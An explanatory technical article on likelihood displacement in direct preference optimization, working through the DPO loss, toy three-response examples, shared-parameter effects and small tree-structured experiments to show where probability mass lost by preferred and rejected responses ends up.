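# Where displaced probability mass goes after direct preference optimization

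## The DPO loss and the accounting of probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it spread fast. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and OLMo, two large families of open models, among the projects that adopted it.

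DPO often makes both answers in a preference pair less probable, though one would expect the better one to become more probable. The lost probability must go to other answers, and whether the model has improved depends a good deal on which ones.

### From preference pairs to the loss

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. It does so one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

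$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response, $y_k$ for the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy".

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate good example responses. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair.

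The preference data consists of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". A person or another model compared the two responses and picked $y_w$.

RLHF uses such data in two stages. The first fits a reward function $r(x,y)$, a score for each response, under the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

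The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference.

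This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, that of the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, which equals the average log of $\pi_\theta$ over $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. That denominator is not a probability distribution, but it becomes one after division by its own sum, $Z(x)$. What remains to minimise is a KL divergence minus the constant $\log Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide:

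$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless, since the sum runs over every response anyone could write. DPO gets round it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting the comparisons by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

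$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. The loss needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. But the cancellation removes $Z(x)$, the only term in the formula that summed over responses outside the pair.

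### The margin

Write $m$ for the margin, the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss on one pair is then $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$, which depends on the policy only through $m$. When training starts from the reference policy, $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. If training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the margin is $\log 0.5 - \log 0.1 = \log 5$. The margin, and therefore the loss, would be the same if the chosen response had become five times as probable and the rejected one's probability had not changed.

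Sasaki and Sato (2026) clearly document the first kind of outcome in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogue comparisons. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 nats (natural-log units). The average for the rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than anyone would run in practice, but it makes the pattern easy to see.

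The chosen response can lose probability even though the gradient of the loss contains a term that pushes it up, because the term that pushes the rejected response down acts on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small training step on one pair moves $\theta$ along $g_w - g_l$. To first order, the margin changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$, which is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and $g_l$ is large enough. In that case, the term that lowers the rejected response also lowers the chosen one by more than the other term raises it.

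A positive margin does not guarantee that the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a hundred times the probability of the chosen one, and training raises the chosen-to-rejected ratio tenfold, the rejected response is still ten times as likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this ratio rises relative to the reference, and bounds the shortfall from the best achievable rate in terms of the excess loss. It notes that both responses may lose probability even when the ratio rises, and that a good score on this measure does not establish that the generated text is better.

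### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, likelihood displacement, and a definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after a training run that reduced the loss. Displacement occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) < \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w \mid x)$$

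that is, if the chosen responses became less probable on average. The definition also applies to a single pair. It mentions only chosen responses, but if training started from the reference policy, the rejected ones must have fallen further on average, or the loss could not have improved.

Several papers reported the effect in 2024, including *From r to Q* on summaries of Reddit posts and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* on school mathematics problems. It remains a problem in 2026. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) both propose new training methods to counter it.

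*From r to Q* also offers an explanation, which starts from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

The right side is negative whenever the two policies differ. The average implicit reward on the reference policy's typical responses therefore has to fall, whatever the training data. If SFT has taught the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, they are roughly its typical responses, so their implicit rewards fall. The experiments are consistent with this. The implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero when training skipped SFT, and on the mathematics problems the drop was larger after SFT on chosen responses. But SFT cannot be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues found similar displacement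 in base models that had never undergone it.

### Three levels of accounting

For any prompt, the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so if some responses lose probability, others must gain the same total amount. This rule is easy to misapply to log-probabilities, because a log-probability can change a lot while the probability itself barely changes.

A single long response with a log-probability of −150 holds $e^{-150}$ of the probability mass, about $7 \times 10^{-66}$, so erasing it completely would free only that much. The chosen responses in Sasaki and Sato started even lower, near −247, so their fall of 61 nats freed too little mass for any other response to gain noticeably. It is therefore imprecise to say that the mass "of the chosen response" went somewhere, except for very short answers, since a one-word reply can hold most of the mass by itself. For a long reply, the fall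 is better read as a sign that many similar responses may also have lost probability, because the same parameters produce them.

Hence the second level, the group of similar responses. For a set $G$,

$$\pi_\theta(G \mid x) = \sum_{y \in G} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A model can decline a request in an enormous number of wordings. Each has a negligible probability, but together they may hold 70% of the mass. Users notice this total because it determines how often the model declines. One can estimate it fairly easily by sampling a few hundred responses and sorting them, though the sorting takes judgement and the estimate depends on which responses count as declining. The exact wording in the training data may lose 10 nats of log-probability without changing the total, if its paraphrases gain the mass it lost.

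The third level is the next token. At each position the model distributes a total probability of one over a finite vocabulary, so shifts in probability can be accounted for exactly. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) run fixed responses through a model before and after training and compare the two distributions at every position. They measure the released mass (the probability lost relative to the base model), the share of it that goes to the top token, and the share that goes to tokens ranked below the 10,000th.

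A drop in a response's probability can be negligible at the sequence level but large at the token level. If the 61-nat fall above were spread evenly over a 200-token response, each token would lose about 0.3 nats, which multiplies its probability by 0.74. Roughly a quarter of each token's probability would then move to other tokens at that position, even though the whole response always had negligible probability. But these shifts matter only when the model reaches those positions, and the probability of reaching position $k$ of a fixed response, $\pi_\theta(y_{<k} \mid x)$, is usually tiny after a few dozen tokens. Token-level measurements on fixed text therefore show how the model would continue from a given point, but not how often it would reach that point when writing on its own.

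Published figures often mix these units. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, another small model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats and rejected ones by 26.35, while the model's most likely output rose by 5.85 and the rest of the distribution, as they measured it, fell by 24.76. These numbers do not sum to zero, and need not, because they are changes in log probability. The 14.45-nat increase in the margin between chosen and rejected responses does not show that responses outside the comparison moved about as much as the rejected ones.

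### Where the mass can go

What remains to ask is which kinds of response gain. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if the gainers are substantially worse. Plenty of cases will fall somewhere between. The literature describes these destinations:

- Other wordings of the chosen response, the standard benign case.
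- Responses absent from the training data, good or bad. Fisch and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that some policies which minimise the DPO loss put nearly all their mass there.
- Degenerate text, such as one token repeated without end, or simply longer text. Li and colleagues produced the repetition with related losses that score responses per token; ordinary DPO at its usual setting left generation intact in their tests.
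- The response the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect.
- Words of opposite meaning, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes".
- Answers worse than the rejected one, such as compliance with a dangerous request where the training pairs should have taught refusal.

These overlap. A response of opposite meaning may also be the one the model favoured before training, and it may or may not appear in the data.

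The terms "unseen", "out-of-distribution" and "bad" are easily confused. Suppose a preference pair for the prompt "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" has "Yes, it is." chosen over "Yes, I think so." Every other string is an unseen response, including ordinary ones like "Yes, Canberra is the capital." An out-of-distribution response is unseen and also either unlike the training data or improbable under the reference policy. A correct answer in Welsh would probably qualify, as would the word "the" repeated forty times. Neither property determines whether a response is bad. The Welsh answer is correct, while "No, it's Sydney" is wrong but fairly ordinary for a model to write.

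Papers do not always distinguish between responses that are outside the pair, unseen, or out-of-distribution. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes the responses that gain probability as neither preferred nor dispreferred, which amounts to "unseen". *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, mass shifts towards out-of-distribution responses. But the fall alone shows only that mass went to responses outside the pair, which could be paraphrases of the chosen answer or nonsense.

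## One comparison among three responses: what the loss leaves open

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the training data contains a single comparison, in which an annotator chose $y_1$ over $y_2$. This makes $y_3$ an unseen response. The reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Real models can give far more answers, but three are enough to show what the loss leaves undecided.

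| Policy | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (unseen) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | log 10 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | log 10 | 0.585 |

Policies A and B both make $y_1$ ten times as probable as $y_2$. The reference policy made them equally probable, so both policies have a margin of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-0.230}) \approx 0.585$. Policy A is roughly what a developer would hope for. Policy B cuts the chosen answer to an eighth of its original probability and the rejected one to an eightieth, and puts 94.5% on an answer that no annotator looked at. If the prompt asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, $y_3$ could be "Yes, Canberra is the capital", which would make policy B harmless, or "No, it's Sydney", which would make it usually wrong.

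A and B both lie on the line of policies $(10t,\ t,\ 1 - 11t)$, where $0 < t \le 1/11$. Every policy on this line has the same loss, so the probability of $y_3$ can be anything from zero to just below one. The probability of the chosen answer can be at most 10/11, because the probabilities must sum to one, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem arises because minimising the loss on a pair puts only one constraint on two probabilities. In the paper's example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, and the optimum requires the first to be 20 times as probable as the second. The pair (0.4, 0.02) meets that requirement with both probabilities higher than before. To show that both can also fall, the paper mistakenly gives (0.001, 0.0002), whose ratio is only 5. The second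 number should be 0.00005, and with that correction the argument holds.

### The rewards behind the two policies

One can read policies A and B as two guesses about how good $y_3$ is. Any policy with positive probabilities is the exact solution of the RLHF objective for some reward function, and the implicit reward formula recovers that function up to a constant. Under policy A, the reward of $y_3$ is 0.12 below that of $y_1$, so in the Bradley–Terry model annotators would pick $y_3$ over $y_1$ 47% of the time. Under policy B, it is 0.36 above, and they would pick $y_3$ 59% of the time.

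This modest difference has a large effect because the closed-form solution divides rewards by $\beta$ before exponentiating them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.48 multiplies the odds by about 126. The data contains no judgement of $y_3$, so it cannot support one guess over the other.

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective does distinguish the two policies, since the divergence from the reference is 0.36 nats for A and 1.34 nats for B. Given a reward for $y_3$, RLHF would balance it against the penalty and select one point on the line. DPO cannot do this because the penalty appears only in the derivation of its loss.

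### Minimisers that put their mass on unseen responses

Several papers prove general versions of this. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that developers have most often used for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. Its Theorem 4.1 states that the policies PPO finds, if it optimises perfectly, form a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

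The proof first shows that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. This follows from the derivation of the DPO loss, because a reward function that fits the comparisons as well as possible has the same loss as the policy it produces, and that loss is the minimum.

To show that the subset is proper, Xu and colleagues give a DPO solution that PPO cannot produce. They also use three answers, with a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a single comparison in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. If the trained policy gives those two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the loss. PPO cannot produce this policy because its closed-form solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

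The theorem's example depends on a reference probability of zero, which an ordinary language model never assigns. It computes next-token probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate a score for each token, then divide by the sum), so every token, and therefore every string, has positive probability. The argument about A and B then shows that any policy DPO could find is also the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the data equally well. The two sets are therefore the same, if we treat the limit $b \to 0$ the same way for both. The theorem is correct for its example, but it does not show that DPO has more bad solutions than PPO when the reference policy is an ordinary language model.

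A difference between the methods would then have to come from somewhere else. A separately trained reward model may generalise differently to $y_3$, for better or worse. PPO also samples answers during training, including unseen ones, and applies the KL penalty to them. Xu and colleagues point to this second difference.

Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The margin of each pair can then grow without limit, independently of the others, so a global minimum requires an infinite margin on every pair for any positive $\beta$ (Proposition 1). This result does not require a zero in the reference policy. Corollary 1 restates it in terms of probabilities. If every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is a global minimiser exactly when the rejected responses have no mass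 in the limit and each chosen response has some, even if only $10^{-30}$. In the three-answer example, (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.001, 0, 0.999) are both global minimisers.

A larger $\beta$ does not exclude the second of these, even though $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It does reduce how far the policy must move to reach a given loss. To bring the loss down to 0.1 with $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ has to grow about six billion times. With $\beta = 0.5$, a factor of 90 is enough. But both figures concern the ratio between the two answers in the pair, and neither limits $y_3$. Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change which solution the policy approaches.

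*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same flatness using linear algebra adapted from earlier work. The vector $\ell$ lists $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every response. Each comparison is a row of a matrix $Q$, with $+1$ at the chosen response, $-1$ at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so $Q\ell$ lists the margins. The loss depends on the policy only through $Q\ell$, so adding any vector $u$ in the null space of $Q$ (where $Qu = 0$) to $\ell$ leaves the loss unchanged.

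Their Proposition 1 states that infinitely many minima put weight on out-of-distribution responses, by which they mean responses absent from the data (unseen ones, in the terms used here). It has two conditions:

1. Some non-zero vector in the null space involves only responses that appear in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one response that does not appear in the data.

The proof takes a minimiser and lowers the log-probabilities of the responses in the data along the direction given by the first condition. It then raises the probabilities of the unseen responses until all the probabilities sum to one again.

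The second condition holds for any realistic dataset. Rafailov and colleagues say the first is harder to meet, and they meet it with contradictory labels, where one annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then both minimise the loss, if we treat the second policy as a limit.

But there need not be a contradiction. For the single comparison above, $Q = (1, -1, 0)$, and the vector $u = (-1, -1, 0)$ involves only $y_1$ and $y_2$ and gives $Qu = 0$. Every preference dataset meets the first condition, because each row of $Q$ has one $+1$ and one $-1$, both at responses in the data, so a vector with the same value at all of those responses always gives zero. Policy B is obtained from policy A by moving in this direction, which subtracts 2.77 from the log-probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and then adding 2.06 to that of $y_3$,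 which makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

The contradictory labels give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. The proof starts from a minimiser, but with one uncontradicted comparison, no policy with positive probabilities minimises the loss. The loss instead keeps falling as the margin grows towards the infinite limit that Fisch and colleagues describe. This matters for the wording of the proposition but less for training, because training stops at some finite loss and the line of equivalent policies exists at every value of the loss.

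Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, analyse whether this ambiguity remains with unlimited data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies answers for comparison, and suppose the loss uses the true preference probability for every pair that $\mu$ can produce. If annotators sometimes disagree, the best margin is finite, but the solution is still not unique if $\mu$ never produces certain answers. Given any solution, we can multiply the probabilities of all the sampled answers by some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and distribute the freed mass over the unsampled answers in any way. This leaves the ratios between sampled answers, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Since $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily small, some solutions put almost no probability on the answers that annotators judged.

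If a million annotators compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ and 55.7% preferred $y_1$, policies A and B would both minimise the loss exactly. More votes on the same two answers would not distinguish the policies, but votes on $y_3$ would. Calandriello and colleagues show that the solution is unique, and equal to the RLHF policy, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and $\mu$ gives every answer positive probability. The second condition is why guarantees for offline training depend so heavily on coverage.

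### Adding the missing constraint

The ambiguity suggests its own remedies. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call it likelihood underdetermination and locate it in one part of the loss. For a single pair, with $z = \beta m$, their decomposition amounts to

$$-\log \sigma(z) = -\frac{z}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

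The first term depends on the label and decreases as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. The second is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so it does not depend on which response the annotator preferred. It is smallest at $z = 0$ and acts as a regulariser that keeps the two log-ratios close. Because it needs no label, one can also compute it for pairs that nobody compared, such as $y_1$ and $y_3$. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs.

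If the regulariser covers all pairs of responses, Corollary 3.3 of Guo and colleagues describes the optimum, provided one exists. The ratio of policy probability to reference probability is the same value, $C$, for every unseen response. It is higher than $C$ for responses that do better than average in their comparisons and lower for those that do worse. Policy A fits this pattern, with ratios of 2 for $y_1$, 0.6 for $y_3$ and 0.2 for $y_2$. Policy B does not, because $y_3$ has a ratio of 4.725 and $y_1$ only 0.125. When there is only one pair, the corollary also guarantees that the chosen response gains probability, because it has the highest ratio and the ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, must average one.

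Nobody can sum over every pair of possible responses, so Guo and colleagues approximate the sum by treating all unseen responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This ties the labelled responses to the unseen group as a whole but does not determine how probability is divided within the group. With the default grouping, if "Yes, Canberra is the capital" and "No, it's Sydney" are both unseen, moving probability from the first to the second would leave the loss unchanged.

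Asadi and colleagues propose a different constraint, which holds $\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l))$ at its reference value for some monotonic function $\varphi$. The two probabilities then cannot move in the same direction, so at the optimum the chosen one rises and the rejected one falls. If $\varphi$ is the identity, $y_3$ keeps its 20%, and a ten-to-one ratio gives (0.727, 0.073, 0.2). They also propose the logarithm, since DPO already computes log-probabilities. In the three-answer example, this would keep the product of the two probabilities at 0.16, and a ten-to-one ratio would require $y_1$ to have an impossible probability of 1.26. They apply the constraint as a penalty, so training would not break down, but the logarithmic version suits long responses with tiny probabilities better than short ones.

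### Each response with its own logit

The existence of a bad minimiser does not mean that training finds it. Gradient descent starts at the reference policy and follows a particular path, which depends on how the parameters produce the probabilities. The simplest arrangement gives each response its own logit, the score that goes into the softmax:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_1} + e^{\theta_2} + e^{\theta_3}}$$

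Here $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = \theta_1 - \theta_2$, because the denominators cancel. The gradient of the margin is therefore $+1$ for $\theta_1$, $-1$ for $\theta_2$ and 0 for $\theta_3$. A gradient step on the loss adds some $\delta > 0$ to $\theta_1$, subtracts the same $\delta$ from $\theta_2$ and leaves $\theta_3$ alone. With learning rate $\eta$, the size of the step is $\delta = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The new probabilities are

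$$\pi_1' = \frac{\pi_1 e^{\delta}}{N}, \qquad \pi_2' = \frac{\pi_2 e^{-\delta}}{N}, \qquad \pi_3' = \frac{\pi_3}{N}, \qquad N = \pi_1 e^{\delta} + \pi_2 e^{-\delta} + \pi_3$$

$N$ is a weighted average of $e^{\delta}$, $e^{-\delta}$ and 1, so it lies strictly between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^{\delta}$. It follows that $y_1$ gains and $y_2$ loses at every step, whatever the step size and the starting point. The unseen answer gains only if $N < 1$, which means

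$$\pi_1(e^{\delta} - 1) < \pi_2(1 - e^{-\delta}) \iff \pi_1 e^{\delta} < \pi_2$$

For a small step, this means that $y_3$ gains probability only while $y_2$ is more probable than $y_1$. The rejected answer loses mass roughly in proportion to its own probability, and raising the chosen answer's logit adds mass to that answer roughly in proportion to its own. If the rejected answer loses more than the chosen one gains, the difference goes to $y_3$, and if it loses less, the difference comes from $y_3$.

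Successive changes to the logits add up, so the same formulas describe a whole training run, with $\delta$ as the total change. Starting from the reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), gradient descent on separate logits reaches (0.795, 0.079, 0.126) at a margin of $\log 10$. This is almost exactly policy A, even though the loss does not distinguish A from B.

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, the unseen answer can gain probability before losing it. From starting probabilities of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the unseen answer rises to 27%, when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are level at 36% each. It returns to 20% when $y_1$ and $y_2$ have exactly swapped probabilities, then declines towards zero. With a more extreme start of (0.001, 0.799, 0.2), the unseen answer peaks at 78%, while $y_1$ and $y_2$ have 11% each. The chosen answer has become 110 times as probable, so there has been no likelihood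 displacement. Someone monitoring only the chosen log-probability would see steady improvement, even though most of the model's outputs at that stage would be $y_3$.

If there are many unseen answers, their probabilities are all divided by the same $N$, so they keep their proportions to one another and the ones that were most probable at the start gain most in absolute terms. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also identifies outputs with high initial probability as likely recipients. According to the paper, this can happen when the chosen response loses probability, or when the rejected one loses probability and the chosen one does not gain enough to offset the loss. Only the second can happen if each response has its own separate logit.

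The same reasoning applies to several pairs for one prompt if no response appears in more than one pair and each gradient step uses all the pairs. Every margin starts at zero, and the update to each pair depends only on its own margin, so the margins stay equal as they grow. Every chosen logit rises by the same $\delta$, every rejected logit falls by $\delta$, and $N$ is again below $e^{\delta}$. Every chosen response therefore gains probability, and as training continues, their total probability approaches 100%.

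Fisch and colleagues make these assumptions, if their separate parameters are taken to be logits. The minimisers that concern them, which put nearly all the mass on unseen responses, exist in that setting, but gradient descent from the reference policy moves away from them. When training uses one pair at a time, a step that raises the probability of one chosen response can slightly lower that of another. If the dataset contains only one pair, this cannot happen, so the chosen response's probability can fall only if responses share parameters.

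### Shared parameters

A single shared parameter is enough. Let $w$ stand for some trait, such as how apologetic the model is. The chosen answer $y_1$ contains one apology, the rejected answer $y_2$ contains two, and the unseen answer $y_3$ contains none. The reference policy has $w = 0$. Changing $w$ from there adds $w$ to the logit of $y_1$ and $2w$ to that of $y_2$, and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. The margin is $w - 2w = -w$, so training lowers $w$.

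The chosen answer's probability first rises from 40% to 41%, then falls, dropping below its starting value once the chosen answer is more than twice as probable as $y_2$. When the ratio reaches ten to one, the policy is (0.164, 0.016, 0.820), with the same loss of 0.585 as A and B. Further training drives the loss towards zero and the probability of $y_3$ towards one. In this case gradient descent does approach one of the bad minimisers in Corollary 1, because the only way to make the rejected answer less likely than the chosen one is to make the model less apologetic, and that eventually lowers the probability of both.

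Some sharing of parameters between responses is unavoidable in a language model. The bag-of-words model that Fisch and colleagues analyse, with one parameter per word, is another simple case. How much harm the sharing does depends on the pair. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ had the trait equally, the two changes to $w$ would cancel.

Guo and colleagues suggest a further cause, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes what a model learned earlier. Pretraining and fine-tuning make both responses in a pair far more probable than meaningless strings, and preference updates may reduce that advantage. They add that nothing restores the lost probability once the margin is wide, because the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ in the gradient approaches zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, though, this factor drops to 1% only at a margin of about 46 nats. At much smaller margins, the gradient still pushes the two responses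 apart, but it does not reverse a fall that they share, because such a fall leaves the loss unchanged.

The shared parameters also determine which unseen response gains probability relative to another. Suppose the example had a fourth answer, so curt that its logit changes by $-w$. By the time $y_1$ is ten times as probable as $y_2$, the odds of the curt answer against $y_3$ have risen tenfold, although neither the curt answer nor $y_3$ appears in the data.

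## Small artificial worlds in which every response can be counted

Each parameter in a neural network affects many responses at once, so the surest way to find out where the mass goes is to train a network and measure it. A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, but several groups have built artificial worlds with few enough responses to track every one.

### A tree with 27 paths

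In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues used a small tree to imitate how a language model writes. Each action stands for a token, and each path through the tree stands for a response. The policy starts at the root and picks one of three actions, $a_0$, $a_1$ or $a_2$, each of which leads to a different state. A second pick leads to one of nine leaves, and a third ends the path. There are 27 possible paths, though the third pick makes no difference to where a path ends.

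The policy was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the demonstrations $(a_0, a_0, a_0)$, $(a_1, a_1, a_0)$ and $(a_2, a_2, a_2)$. They then trained it on a single preference pair, with $(a_1, a_1, a_0)$ chosen over $(a_0, a_0, a_0)$. Because $(a_2, a_2, a_2)$ is not in that pair, it counts as an unseen response, even though the network had already learned to produce it.

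They tried three losses, each a function of $\beta m$, where $m$ is the margin:

- DPO uses $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, which always rewards a wider margin, though less and less.
- IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses $(\beta m - 1)^2$, which aims for a margin of exactly $1/\beta$.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses $\max(0, 1 - \beta m)$, which stops pushing once the margin reaches $1/\beta$.

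The target margins for IPO and SLiC are 100, 10 and 2 nats when $\beta$ is 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. IPO and SLiC, like DPO, do not determine the probability of unseen responses.

Each loss moved a substantial share of the mass to unseen paths, concentrating it on just a few. The two paths in the pair could lose much of their probability. The trends were similar at every $\beta$, including 0.5, where IPO's target is only about a sevenfold increase in the chosen-to-rejected ratio.

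With a single pair in the data, the chosen path can lose probability only through parameters it shares with other paths. This may happen because the rejected path is $a_0$ three times and the chosen path also ends in $a_0$. A network that learns to make $a_0$ less likely in general will also make it less likely at the end of the chosen path.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy ignored its position and used the same three action probabilities at every step. The demonstrations contain $a_0$ four times, $a_1$ twice and $a_2$ three times, so fine-tuning would give probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, and the chosen path would start with a probability of 2.2%. Gradient descent on the preference then raises the logit of $a_1$ and lowers that of $a_0$ by the same amount. The chosen path's probability rises to about 4.5% and then declines. At a margin of 12 nats it is 0.4%, while that of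 $(a_1, a_1, a_1)$, which appears nowhere in the data, is 79%. This displacement would be benign, since $(a_1, a_1, a_1)$ reaches the same leaf as the chosen path. A recurrent network can tell its positions apart, so the effect should be weaker there, but any sharing between positions would contribute to it.

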